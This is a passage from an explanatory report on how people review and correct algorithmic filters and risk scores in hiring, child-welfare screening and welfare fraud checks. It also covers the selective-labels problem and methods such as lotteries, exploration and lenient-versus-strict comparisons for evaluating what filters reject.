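Bommasani and colleagues did not observe what employers decided after receiving a recommendation. They treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection because each position had an average of 2,404 applications, too many for people to read. This assumes that no person saw these applicants, which is reasonable but unconfirmed.

The share of repeat applicants who are never shortlisted depends on how often employers shortlist people the models did not recommend. A footnote in the paper cites a study by Fabris and colleagues of hiring with fewer applicants, in which people ranked in the bottom half made the shortlist between 18% and 31% of the time. If employers using pymetrics had shortlisted 18% of the people the models did not recommend, and each employer had decided independently, someone rejected by all ten models would have had an 86%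 chance of making at least one shortlist. The share of ten-time applicants with no shortlist would have fallen from 4% to less than 1%.

Employers with thousands of applications almost certainly rescued fewer people than that. Even a modest rate of second looks would still matter to someone who applied many times, but the data don't show whether the rate was 18% or zero.

The number of applicants may also have kept some people whom pymetrics recommended from reaching a reviewer. If 58.2% of 2,404 applicants got a recommendation, a typical position would have had about 1,400 people left to consider. That is too many applications for a recruiter to read closely for one job, so many employers must have narrowed the field in another way. Some clients received grades finer than yes or no, such as "highly recommend" or five tiers, and may have started with the highest-graded applicants.

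### An audit without a record of the searches

Galdón-Clavell, who audited the process at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, could see what people decided after the filter but not what the filter had done. She divided the process into seven stages, from an employer's vacancy to the employer's interviews and choice. In between, the agency assigns the vacancy to one analyst, who chooses the search terms for the TalentClue platform and then picks the shortlist.

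The same analyst therefore sets up the filter and reviews its results. This gives the analyst more control than most reviewers have, because an analyst who doubts the results can search again with different terms. But it also lets one person's assumptions affect both steps. An analyst who thinks a job needs a certain kind of career may search for that career and then prefer the people who have it. No colleague checks either step, and the agency cannot compare one analyst's decisions with another's.

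The final review has no protocol or set criteria, and analysts do not record why they include or exclude anyone. The agency does not systematically track what happens to shortlisted candidates afterward.

In the records that existed, Galdón-Clavell found that women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those recorded as hired. These shares look fair, but the hiring records must be incomplete if employers don't routinely report back. Gender gaps appeared at the shortlisting stage and depended on the job.

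| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |

For jobs paying less than €15,000, men and women had almost equal chances. As at pymetrics, the auditor found differences within particular kinds of job that did not show in the overall figure. Women aged 46 to 55 also did worse than men of the same age, with a ratio of 0.77.

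### What the missing records prevent

The audit can't show why women were less likely to make these shortlists. The women in the pool might have had less relevant experience, TalentClue might have returned a weaker selection of them, or analysts might have preferred men. The data didn't include skills, qualifications or work experience, so Galdón-Clavell couldn't compare people who were equally suited to a job. These explanations call for different remedies, since training analysts not to discriminate won't help if the problem is the platform.

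The most striking gap is among people aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6% of Barcelona's workforce but are effectively absent from the dataset. The auditor could not establish whether anybody had rejected them. They may not have registered, employers' requirements may have ruled them out, or someone may have removed them from the data before the audit. Analysts may also have filtered them out, since TalentClue allows searches by age and sex and nobody recorded which filters analysts used.

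Missing records can also make a biased process look fair. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are equally suitable for a job, and the analyst's search returns 80 of the men and 40 of the women. The analyst then shortlists 10% of each group returned, or eight men and four women. An auditor who has records only of the returned profiles will calculate a ratio of 1 between the women's and men's shortlisting rates. The ratio for the whole process is 0.5, and all of the disparity came from the search. The ratios in the Barcelona audit may therefore understate or overstate the disparity in the whole process, depending on whom the searches left out.

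The same problem makes the one encouraging trend in the data hard to interpret. Between 2017 and 2022, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points to 1.3. Some narrowing was to be expected because overall shortlisting rates fell from roughly 18% to 9%, but that doesn't seem to explain all of it. If those were the average rates for equal numbers of men and women, the ratio of women's rate to men's would have risen from about 0.69 to 0.87. Without a record of the searches, we can't tell whether analysts became fairer or their searches started to exclude women who would previously have appeared and been turned down.

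### Access to the rejected pile and records of it

Whether reviewers can reach rejected candidates is a separate matter from whether anyone can later find out who those candidates were.

| | Jobindex | pymetrics | Barcelona Activa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could reviewers reach people the filter left out? | Yes, by searching the database | Unknown, and it probably varied by employer | Yes, by running another search |
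| Did they? | Yes, for most of the people they contacted | Unknown | Unknown |
| Who had a record of the people left out? | Jobindex | The vendor | Nobody |
| Which human decisions could researchers see? | Views, clicks and contacts | None | Shortlisting, without reasons |
| What did they know about results? | Candidates' replies, but not hires | Nothing | Incomplete information about hires |

Jobindex is the only one of the three systems whose logs show people looking beyond the filter's results. Analysts in Barcelona could have done the same by running a second search, and may have done so every day, but their searches left no record. An agency could fix this fairly easily by saving each set of search terms with the profiles it returned. Galdón-Clavell recommends documenting the search terms and making access to the vendor's data a condition of buying the software.

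The pymetrics record was the most complete of the three and the hardest for outsiders to access. It linked rejections across employers, which no single employer could have done. The company had no veto over the findings Bommasani and colleagues published, but their agreement ended on 31 December 2025 and required the university to delete the data within 24 hours. Anyone who wants to check the results, or find out whether employers reconsidered the rejected applicants, will need new permission from the company.

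None of these studies can measure the filter's recall, because nobody assessed whether the people it left out were suitable. Jobindex could do this now by having recruiters judge a random sample of CVs from outside the slate. Barcelona Activa would first have to record whom its searches exclude.

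## Public agencies where staff see a risk score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model scores reports of suspected child maltreatment, and a person sees every report it scores, so this is an attached score as described earlier. Unlike Barcelona's employment agency, the county kept records of the scores and the decisions, which let researchers check what staff did when the score was wrong.

### From a phone call to a decision

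Allegheny County has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. State law requires an investigation when a caller alleges certain serious kinds of abuse. Staff decide whether to investigate the other reports, which made up 79% of the total in 2017.

A screener takes the call, looks up everyone involved in the county's databases, and assesses the danger to the children. The screener also runs the tool, which calculates a score from 1 to 20 from hundreds of recorded facts on matters such as past child-welfare cases, criminal history and mental health treatment. A supervisor then reads the screener's report, recommendation and score, and makes the final decision. The order of the screener's steps may vary in practice. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes screeners making their recommendation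 before they run the tool, while *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes them using the score to make it.

The first version of the tool predicted whether a court would remove each child from home within two years and whether somebody would report the child again. The screen showed the highest score for any child on either prediction. Later versions predict only removal. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Removal is only a rough stand-in for harm, because it also depends on what the agency and the court do.

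In the first version, a removal score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory screen-in", though a supervisor could decide not to investigate after documenting a reason. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the more recent rules. If the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16, the default is to investigate. If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, the default is not to investigate. Supervisors can override either default. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

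Supervisors used this power often. Staff followed 61% of the flags between December 2016 and November 2018, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Cheng and colleagues put the figure at 79%, but they counted children instead of reports and used scores that the county had corrected afterwards.

### What staff did when the score was wrong

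The county had to correct those scores because the tool had used wrong data. For roughly the tool's first year and a half, the live database queries sometimes returned a zero where a family had a history.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that staff saw with recalculated ones for 11,802 reports that staff could choose whether to investigate. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. The researchers then grouped cases with similar displayed scores by whether the score was too low, correct or too high. If staff had relied only on the displayed score, they would have investigated all three groups at the same rate.

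Staff did not simply copy the displayed score. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. Investigators don't see the score, so they can't have been copying it. They opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose score had been too low, and for 15% of the others.

The results were weaker for families whose scores were too high. Staff investigated 66% of all cases that displayed a mandatory flag and 57% of those that displayed one by mistake. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparably clear sign that staff discounted scores that were too high.

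Staff would have investigated some of those families even without the mistaken flags, though the data can't show how many. They investigated about 45% of cases overall, and a family wrongly flagged at 18 might have had a correct score of 16.

It is also unclear how much the flag itself changed decisions. Before the tool, staff investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for a mandatory flag, and afterwards they investigated 71%. But among the cases that qualified afterwards, the rate was about the same whatever score the fault displayed, even when the removal score shown was more than 12 points too low. If the flag had caused the increase, staff should have investigated a smaller share of the qualifying cases that didn't display one. There may have been too few cases with such large errors to reveal a difference, or the cases affected by the fault may have been unusual in other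 ways.

The recalculated score is only the number the model would have produced from the right data, not the child's true risk. The study therefore shows that staff could often compensate for bad inputs. It provides much less evidence about whether they could recognise cases where the inputs were right but the model weighted them badly.

Staff also did not discover the fault by correcting individual cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have spotted it if the tool had displayed its inputs. But they also suggest that staff might then have trusted those inputs, stopped checking the original records, and missed more errors.

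### What screeners knew that the model didn't

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff could correct the score because they had heard the allegation and could open the county's records themselves. When the tool read a family's history as zero, the screener could still find the real history in the database. Many of the staff had also made these decisions without a score before.

Kawakami and colleagues later saw this kind of checking when they spent about 37 hours in 2021 observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. In one case, staff overrode a score that seemed high mainly because the tool had counted the child's father. The screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, staff overrode a low score because the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative who was missing from the tool's data.

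Screeners also considered why a record looked the way it did. Parents in a custody dispute may report each other repeatedly, and each report can raise the score. Someone who has spoken to the callers may recognise these as "retaliation reports", but the model has only the number of reports and, since 2018, the broad category of allegation, such as neglect or substance abuse.

This explanation fits the evidence well, although nobody has tested it in Allegheny by giving some screeners more information than others. Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites a Colorado study by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, in which staff relied less on the algorithm when they had better information from other sources. The explanation also helps explain the contrast with the earlier hiring experiments, in which reviewers had a few facts or a few minutes per candidate and no separate source to check against.

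A second source helps only if it doesn't contain the same mistake. If neighbours or teachers report Black families too readily, the bias affects both the call the screener hears and the number of past reports the model counts. Five of the nine screeners told Cheng and colleagues that they considered a family's race to account for biased reporting. A screener who took every caller at their word would be relying on a second source with much the same error as the model.

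### The racial gap with and without staff

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the score had made the decisions alone. No agency had done this, but critics feared that one might, for instance to save money. The researchers applied a hypothetical policy to children reported between August 2016 and May 2018, under which every child with a corrected score of 15 or more would be investigated and no others. They chose 15 because the tool's display labelled scores of 15 and above as high risk, and because the policy would have led to about as many investigations as staff ordered.

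They found that the policy would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. When staff used the tool, the gap was 9 points. The county then supplied better data, which removed errors in identifying children and active cases. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations with this data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

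| Corrected data | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

When staff used the tool, the gap was much smaller than the score alone would have produced, but almost the same as before the county introduced the tool. Staff therefore mostly kept the score from widening the existing gap.

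The corrected data also weaken one reason for choosing 15 as the threshold, because the hypothetical policy would have investigated about 59% of these Black and white children, while staff investigated about 47%. The threshold doesn't explain the result, though. Investigating only the children with mandatory flags would have covered 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. That is far fewer children than staff investigated, but the gap of 11.7 points is still larger than the staff's.

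Staff overrode the score in both directions. In the original data, they declined to investigate 22.3% of Black children and 17.6% of white children whom the score alone would have selected. They also investigated 13.1% of Black children and about 19.5% of white children whom the score would have left out. (The paper prints 29.5% for white children, but that doesn't fit its totals.) Cheng and colleagues think staff narrowed the racial gap partly by discounting high scores that seemed to come from a family's long contact with public services, which is more common among Black families.

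A smaller gap does not necessarily mean better decisions, because the groups might differ in how many children are at risk. The evidence on accuracy is inconclusive. In the original data, the score alone would have been correct for 51.0% of children, and staff were correct for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the score would have been correct for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. Such comparisons are also unreliable because the decision to investigate affects the outcomes used to judge it, and nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the cases that staff dismissed.

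An agency deciding whether to adopt a score needs instead to compare staff who have it with staff who don't. Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites research by Rittenhouse and colleagues, who used reports that the tool couldn't affect as a comparison group. They estimated that the tool cut the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk cases from 10.6 points to 1.8. That is far more than the change in the table, but the table covers all risk levels and isn't adjusted for other trends. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection outside Allegheny, found that access to a score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. The county's summary comes from the agency that runs the tool, but the field experiment is some independent evidence that a score can help staff treat families more evenly.

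### How staff guessed at the model

Staff corrected the score even though most of those Kawakami and colleagues interviewed knew very little about which facts the model used or how it weighed them. The county had published this information online but told staff little about it, because the designers worried that screeners would adjust what they entered to get the score they wanted.

Staff tried to work out how the tool produced its scores. Screeners guessed the score before running the tool and sometimes made a game of it. They also ran it with and without a particular family member included to see how much the score changed. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 between runs with no apparent change in the information, and such experiences made some staff distrust the tool.

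The staff's theories about the score were often partly right. They were broadly correct that repeated reports raised the score and that younger children got higher scores. They also thought that adding people to a report raised the score. This was true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but more children lowered it. Years after the county had added the type of allegation to the model, some staff thought it made little difference.

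A screener who misunderstands how the model works may wrongly override its score. For example, a screener who thinks the model left out an allegation may give it extra weight when the score already accounts for it. Secrecy also didn't entirely prevent staff from adjusting their entries. One participant, who believed the type of allegation affected the score, avoided entering too many allegations if they might unfairly raise it.

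Still, the screener who knew that a father was in jail could see that his record was irrelevant without knowing the model's weights. For errors of that kind, at least, knowing the case mattered more than understanding the model. An explanation of the score might have helped with subtler errors, and several screeners said they would pay more attention to the score if they understood it.

### Pressure to agree

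The evidence that staff corrected wrong scores comes from 2016 and 2017, when the tool was new. There are several reasons to think staff may have become more deferential since then.

By 2021 staff knew that an analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the high-risk default. Some told Kawakami and colleagues that they occasionally followed the score against their own judgment because they didn't want to seem to ignore the tool. Staff also had to explain each override in writing, which they found tedious, and they rarely got a useful reply. They believed they disagreed with the tool less than they once had.

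Investigations of children labeled high-risk rose substantially after a later version of the tool was introduced, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023). But the share of investigated children whom the agency accepted for services fell by 8 percentage points. Policy changes may have caused part of the drop, since the share also fell for abuse reports that the county must investigate regardless of the score.

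Staff turnover could matter too. At least four of the nine screeners in 2021 had never done the job without the tool. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that the decisions of less experienced workers followed the score more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job before the score existed. New screeners might be right to follow the score if it is better than their own judgment. But they may also be less able to notice when it is wrong, because they have had less practice reading a family's records without it.

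### A score that decides who gets a close look

Other agencies use a model to decide which cases get close attention. In 2023 Amsterdam piloted a model called Smart Check on applications for social assistance. According to the municipality's entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, the model used 15 data points to label an application "research-worthy" or "not research-worthy", and an employee of the enforcement department then checked the label.

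The employee therefore knew that a model had judged the application. The description doesn't make clear whether the employee checked every label or only the applications the model had flagged. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the city's internal documents, Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer applicants and reject a higher share of those it investigated. This suggests that most unflagged applications would go ahead without an investigation, since the city couldn't have reduced the number of investigations if staff had examined unflagged applications just as closely.

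Both of those goals concern the passed set, which here means the applications that the model sends for investigation. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applications are incorrect. Under the old method, staff investigate 300 and find 60 of the incorrect ones. With the model, they investigate 150 and find 45. The city has halved the number of investigations and raised the share that end in rejection from 20% to 30%, but it has also missed 15 more incorrect applications. (These numbers are invented.)

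That could still be a good trade, because it would spare 135 honest applicants an investigation. A project summary on openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the city couldn't determine whether it discriminated. According to a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, however, the city found in the pilot that the system was still not fair and effective. Even with fewer false positives overall, the model could have discriminated, since the remaining ones could have fallen mainly on particular groups.

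Amsterdam's investigators could have learned facts about flagged applicants that were not among the model's 15 data points. But if nobody investigated the unflagged applications, staff would have lacked, for those applications, the kind of independent information that let Allegheny's staff correct low scores.

Allegheny has a similar limit one step later, because no investigator visits a family whose report the supervisor dismisses. But the county gets some independent information about every family before that decision, with little extra work, because someone has to answer the phone anyway. A welfare office could have an employee read each application closely before the model labels it, but this would use up much of the time the model was supposed to save.

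## What outcomes reveal about rejected cases and overrides

A welfare office that investigates only the applications its model flags learns which of those were incorrect, but not how many incorrect applications it did not flag. An employer that checks its filter against job performance has the same problem, because it can observe the performance of only the people it hired. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes it as having to evaluate a new way of making decisions with data from the old one.

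A firm tends to correct a filter that is too generous to a group but not one that is too harsh, because it sees only how the people it hires perform. Suppose 100 career changers apply to a firm every year, and 40 of them would do the job well. The filter puts their chance of doing well at 10% and rejects anyone below 25%, so it rejects all 100, and the firm never gets a performance review that would show the estimate was wrong. If the filter had instead given a 40% chance to a group whose real chance was 10%, the firm would have hired some of them, seen most of them struggle and corrected the score.

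Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, describe two common ways of training hiring models that make this worse. Some models are trained to predict which applicants recruiters chose to interview, and others to predict who got the job, with everyone who wasn't interviewed counted as a failure. Both methods treat the firm's past rejections as evidence that it was right to reject those applicants.

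### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers have long known about a version of this problem. Confirming a disease often requires an invasive procedure such as a biopsy, and doctors mostly order one for patients who already seem ill. The resulting error, called *verification bias*, can make a diagnostic test look much better at finding disease than it is.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a test is positive for 60 of them and for 90 healthy people. Doctors biopsy all 150 patients who test positive and a tenth of the 850 who test negative. Those 850 include 40 ill patients, and the biopsies find about four of them. The hospital's records then contain about 64 confirmed cases, 60 of which the test caught. Recall calculated from these records is about 94%, although the test caught only 60% of the ill patients.

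Multiplying the four by ten gives the right number of cases the test missed if the doctors picked the negative patients for biopsy at random, but the result is too high if they picked the patients who looked most ill.

### How retraining can preserve the mistake

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a small example in which a bad filter gets worse as data comes in. In lending terms, 90% of applicants are type A and 10% are type B, and all of them would repay. The lender's model has one adjustable number, which sets how strongly it prefers B to A. The lender accepts everyone when this number is zero and only type B when it is higher.

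If the lender could see whether every applicant would have repaid, retraining would push its preference for type B to zero. But a lender that starts with even a slight preference for type B sees only the records of type B borrowers, all of whom repaid. Retraining pushes that preference to the highest value the model allows. The lender has a perfect repayment record the whole time, even though it turns away 90% of the good borrowers.

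The example is artificial, because the model cannot favor A. The researchers also simulated a more realistic lending market, using American credit scores and 400 rounds of retraining. The model trained only on accepted borrowers ended up further from the right answer than one that accounted for what rejected applicants might have done. Adding data from earlier rounds made almost no difference.

The better model assumed that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying, so the accepted ones put limits on the chances of those just below the threshold. By the end, those limits averaged about 16% and 24% for rejected applicants. But a lender has to know how quickly the chance of repayment can change between similar applicants, and Valdrighi and colleagues point out that it can't learn this from accepted applicants alone. In one version, they estimated it from a small group of applicants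 accepted at random.

### Comparing lenient and strict decision makers

Some methods need no new data because they use disagreements among past decision-makers. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) proposed one in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Suppose a company assigns applications to recruiters at random. Out of 100 applications each, a lenient recruiter interviews 20 people and a strict one interviews 10. To test a model, we take the lenient recruiter's 20, whose interview results we know, and drop the 10 that the model ranks lowest. If more of the remaining 10 passed than of the strict recruiter's 10, the model used 10 interview places better than the strict recruiter did.

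This works only if the recruiters receive similar applicants. The model also benefits from the lenient recruiter's judgment, since that recruiter has already removed 80 people. It provides no information about those 80, because nobody knows how they would have done.

An automated filter usually removes the variation this method needs, because it applies one threshold to everyone, while two recruiters may apply different ones. Cowgill (2020) warns in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* that adopting algorithms may eliminate the useful accidental experiments created by inconsistent human decisions. An employer could recreate some of these experiments by randomly varying the threshold between vacancies.

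### Reporting a range instead of a single number

Without assumptions about the rejected cases, an evaluator can only give a range for the filter's error rate. In the running example of 1,000 applicants, 130 of the 200 who passed were unqualified. If none of the 800 rejected applicants were qualified, the error rate across the whole pool is 13%. If all 800 were qualified, it is 93%.

A range that wide sounds useless, but it can still support a firm conclusion about whether a better filter exists. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, consider whether an organisation could replace its algorithm with one that makes fewer errors for both of two groups without widening the gap in how often it selects them. In some cases the answer is yes whatever the missing outcomes are, and they show how to construct the better algorithm.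 If an employer's records show that most of the people it accepts with a certain profile fail, for instance, rejecting that profile would reduce errors no matter how good the rejected pile is. (The employer would still need to check the effect on each group.)

Liu and colleagues get a single estimate by assuming that outcomes are *missing at random*, meaning that among people with the same recorded characteristics, those with known outcomes do no better or worse on average than those with unknown outcomes. They also require that everyone had some chance of having their outcome observed. A hard cut violates that requirement because people below the threshold had no chance.

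### Heart patients whom doctors did not test

The assumption that outcomes are missing at random can fail badly when the person who decided whom to accept knew something that isn't in the model's data. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found an example in emergency medicine, where doctors select patients with a suspected heart problem for catheterisation, an invasive examination of the arteries.

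The researchers trained three models on patients at an American hospital who had this examination. Each model used an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to predict whether the patient would get a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. The researchers then applied the models to 65,854 emergency visits in which the patient had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, and checked which of these patients had a major cardiac event within 30 days.

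They also tested models trained in Chongqing, China, to recognise particular diagnoses. All the patients in the training data had had their arteries examined. The table shows how often each model ranks a patient who had the outcome above one who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| What the model learned to predict | Examined patients: stent or bypass | Untested patients: major cardiac event |
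|---|---|---|
| Stent or bypass (three models) | 0.74 to 0.77 | 0.38 to 0.48 |
| Heart attack from a blocked artery | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Unstable angina | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Any of the main acute coronary conditions | 0.69 | 0.52 |

The three models in the top row did well on patients like those they were trained on, but worse than chance on everyone else. A hospital that evaluated them only on examined patients would have thought they worked.

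Schubert and colleagues explain this by the reasons doctors have for testing. Some heart conditions, such as unstable angina, may not show up on an ECG. A patient with a normal ECG gets an invasive examination only if something else is worrying, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients with normal ECGs have a hidden condition, and doctors examine 45 of those 50 along with 45 of the healthy ones. Half of the examined patients with normal ECGs are then ill. Suppose also that 250 of 1,000 patients with abnormal ECGs are ill, and doctors examine nearly all of them. About a quarter of those examined are ill. A model trained on the examined patients will learn that a normal ECG is twice as dangerous as an abnormal one. Among the patients nobody examined, only five of the 910 with normal ECGs are ill, so the truth is the reverse. (These numbers are invented.)

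The results for separate diagnoses support this explanation. The model for blocked arteries, which often leave signs on an ECG, still worked on untested patients. Of the patients it scored lowest, 2.7% had a cardiac event, compared with 30.5% of those it scored highest. For the unstable angina model, the rate fell from 34.3% among patients with the lowest scores to 5.7% among those with the highest.

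Part of the change may come from the table's two columns measuring different outcomes, and a cardiac event within a month is only a rough sign that doctors missed something. But the reversal also appeared in simulations where the researchers knew the truth. It persisted when they adjusted for which ECGs were more likely to lead to testing, but not when they adjusted for the actual reasons for testing. A hospital would rarely have a full record of those reasons.

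Something similar could happen in hiring. A recruiter who interviews a person with a weak résumé usually has a reason, such as a colleague's recommendation. If the recommendation isn't in the data, a model trained on interview results might treat weak résumés as a good sign.

### Admitting some rejected cases at random

A lottery avoids the problem of hidden reasons because chance decides whose outcome we see. An employer with 800 rejected applicants could interview 40 of them, chosen at random. If four passed, the best estimate would be that 10% of all the rejected applicants, or 80 people, would pass. With a sample this small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 24%. The method still assumes that interviewers treat the lottery's candidates like any others, so it is safer not to tell them which candidates came from the lottery. Unlike an audit sample, which relies on reviewers'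 judgments of the rejected items, a lottery shows how rejected people perform.

Testing rejected cases can be expensive or burdensome. Forty extra interviews take perhaps a week of somebody's time, but forty extra loans to people who may not repay are more expensive, and investigating a random sample of dismissed child-welfare reports would put families through an intrusive process. An interview also shows only whether an applicant can pass it, so a firm that wants to know about job performance has to hire some of the rejected applicants.

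Cowgill's field experiment used a lottery for a different group, candidates a model favoured. A large company received about 40,000 applications for software engineering jobs at one location. It trained a model on past applications to predict who would get an offer, and the model gave about 800 of the new applicants at least a 10% chance. The company gave each of these applicants a 50% chance of a guaranteed interview and left the decision on the rest to its human screeners as usual. Neither the screeners nor the interviewers knew about the experiment.

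Of every 100 candidates the model favoured, the screeners alone would have interviewed about 50, and the guarantee raised this to about 80. Most of the others had withdrawn, usually to take another job. The screeners would have rejected the extra 30, most often for a lack of qualifications. About 37% of those 30 got an offer, so the screeners alone would have turned away about 11 employable people per 100. According to Cowgill, the extra candidates were 14% more likely to get an offer than those whom both the model and the screeners chose. Those who took the job also wrote more code.

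These figures warrant some caution because the March 2020 draft has placeholders for several comparisons, and Cowgill (2023) still listed the study as a working paper.

The experiment is good evidence that people wrongly reject candidates. It can't show how many good candidates the model rejected, because it gave no guaranteed interviews to anyone the model scored below 10%. Those applicants went to the human screeners, and one figure suggests that this mattered a great deal. The 800 people the model favoured accounted for about 30% of the company's hires from the pool, so about 70% came from below the line. If the company had used the model as a hard cut at 10%, it would have lost most of the people it hired. (It chose 10% because of how many interviews it could manage, and might have set a hard cut lower.)

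### Why a model trained on biased decisions can still help

The company's model learned from the screeners' records and counted everyone they had rejected as a failure. This practice can do harm, so it is surprising that the model still found people the screeners had overlooked. Cowgill attributes this to the screeners' inconsistency. They sometimes interviewed candidates of a kind they usually rejected, and those interviews showed how such people performed.

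Suppose recruiters repeatedly choose between a conventional candidate, who would pass the interview 20% of the time, and an unconventional one, who would pass 60% of the time. If they pick the unconventional candidate in one case out of ten, 6% of unconventional candidates (10% of 60%) and 18% of conventional ones (90% of 20%) are recorded as successes. The model will then always choose the conventional candidate and do worse than the recruiters. If they pick the unconventional candidate in three cases out of ten, the figures are 18% and 14%, and the model will always choose the unconventional one.

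Inconsistent recruiters produce better training data than consistently biased ones, but only if they sometimes accept candidates from groups that are usually rejected. If no recruiter ever gives a certain group a chance, the model has no outcomes from that group to learn from. Once the model makes the decisions, recruiters' inconsistency no longer adds new training data.

### Favouring applicants about whom little is known

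Li and colleagues studied a way to continue those experiments deliberately. They used 88,666 applications for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science at a Fortune 500 company. Its recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés alone, and only 10% of the interviews led to a hire.

The researchers compared two models. A standard one picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. An exploring one added a bonus for uncertainty:

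score = predicted chance + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty is larger for applicants whose characteristics are rare in the training data. Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 12% with an uncertainty of 2 points, and another has 10% with an uncertainty of 6. The standard model ranks the first applicant higher. The exploring model adds a bonus for uncertainty, which raises their scores to about 16% and 22%, so it ranks the second higher. The bonus shrinks as the company learns more about people like the second applicant, so these applicants keep their advantage only if they turn out to be good.

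| | Recruiters | Standard model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Estimated share who would be hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

By these estimates, both models chose better than the recruiters, but the standard model more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected. The exploring model's slightly lower hiring rate can be seen as a tradeoff for learning.

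Many of the people the models selected never had an interview, so the models' hiring rates in the table come from interviewed applicants with similar records. This again assumes that outcomes are missing at random. The assumption is more plausible here than in the emergency department, because the recruiters never met the applicants and saw little that wasn't in the data. They did see some details the models lacked, such as a university's name rather than just its rank.

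Li and colleagues also checked the assumption by comparing lenient and strict recruiters. The company had assigned applicants to recruiters at random. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. The applicants strict recruiters passed did no better in interviews, though they should have if recruiters could spot good applicants in ways the data missed. Among borderline applicants, whom only a lenient recruiter would pass, those the exploring model scored highly were more likely to be hired.

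This was a reconstruction from old records, so the exploring model could learn only from people the recruiters had interviewed. If it selected 50 theatre graduates and the company had interviewed five of them, it got results for only those five. A hire also reflects the company's judgment, which might share the recruiters' biases.

Exploration takes fewer resources than a lottery because it picks applicants whose quality is uncertain but who might be very good. They are selected for that potential, so their results can't be used to estimate how many qualified people are in the rejected pile.

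### What overrides can show

Overrides also provide outcomes for people a filter marked down. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied companies that tested applicants for low-skilled service jobs and showed managers the results. Managers who more often chose lower-scoring applicants over higher-scoring ones hired employees who left sooner. This suggests that many of those managers would have done better to follow the test.

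A filter can reject qualified people even when overrides succeed less often than the cases it passes. Suppose a manager looks through the 800 rejected applicants in the running example, 30 of whom are qualified, and hires ten, two of whom turn out to be qualified. That 20% success rate is much better than chance, since only 3.75% of the rejected applicants were qualified, but the overrides would look like a mistake compared with the 35% success rate among people who passed the filter. Another 28 qualified people are still in the rejected pile.

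The people a manager hires against the filter's advice are not a random sample of those it rejected. A manager who favours friends may choose some of the worst, and those hires will do badly even if many good candidates remain. A manager with useful private information may choose the best, and their success will make the rejected candidates look better as a group than they are. We would have to compare the overrides with whoever would otherwise have got the job to judge whether they were good decisions, and we would need to know about the rejected candidates who weren't hired to judge the whole group.

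Cowgill's experiment concerned overrides in the other direction, where a person rejects a candidate the model recommends. When screeners didn't know the model's recommendation, they agreed with it on about 60% of the candidates who hadn't withdrawn. When they knew it, they agreed on 85%. That deference probably helped the company, because the candidates they would have rejected did well. It would not have helped good candidates whom the model had scored too low.

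### Missed cases that surface later

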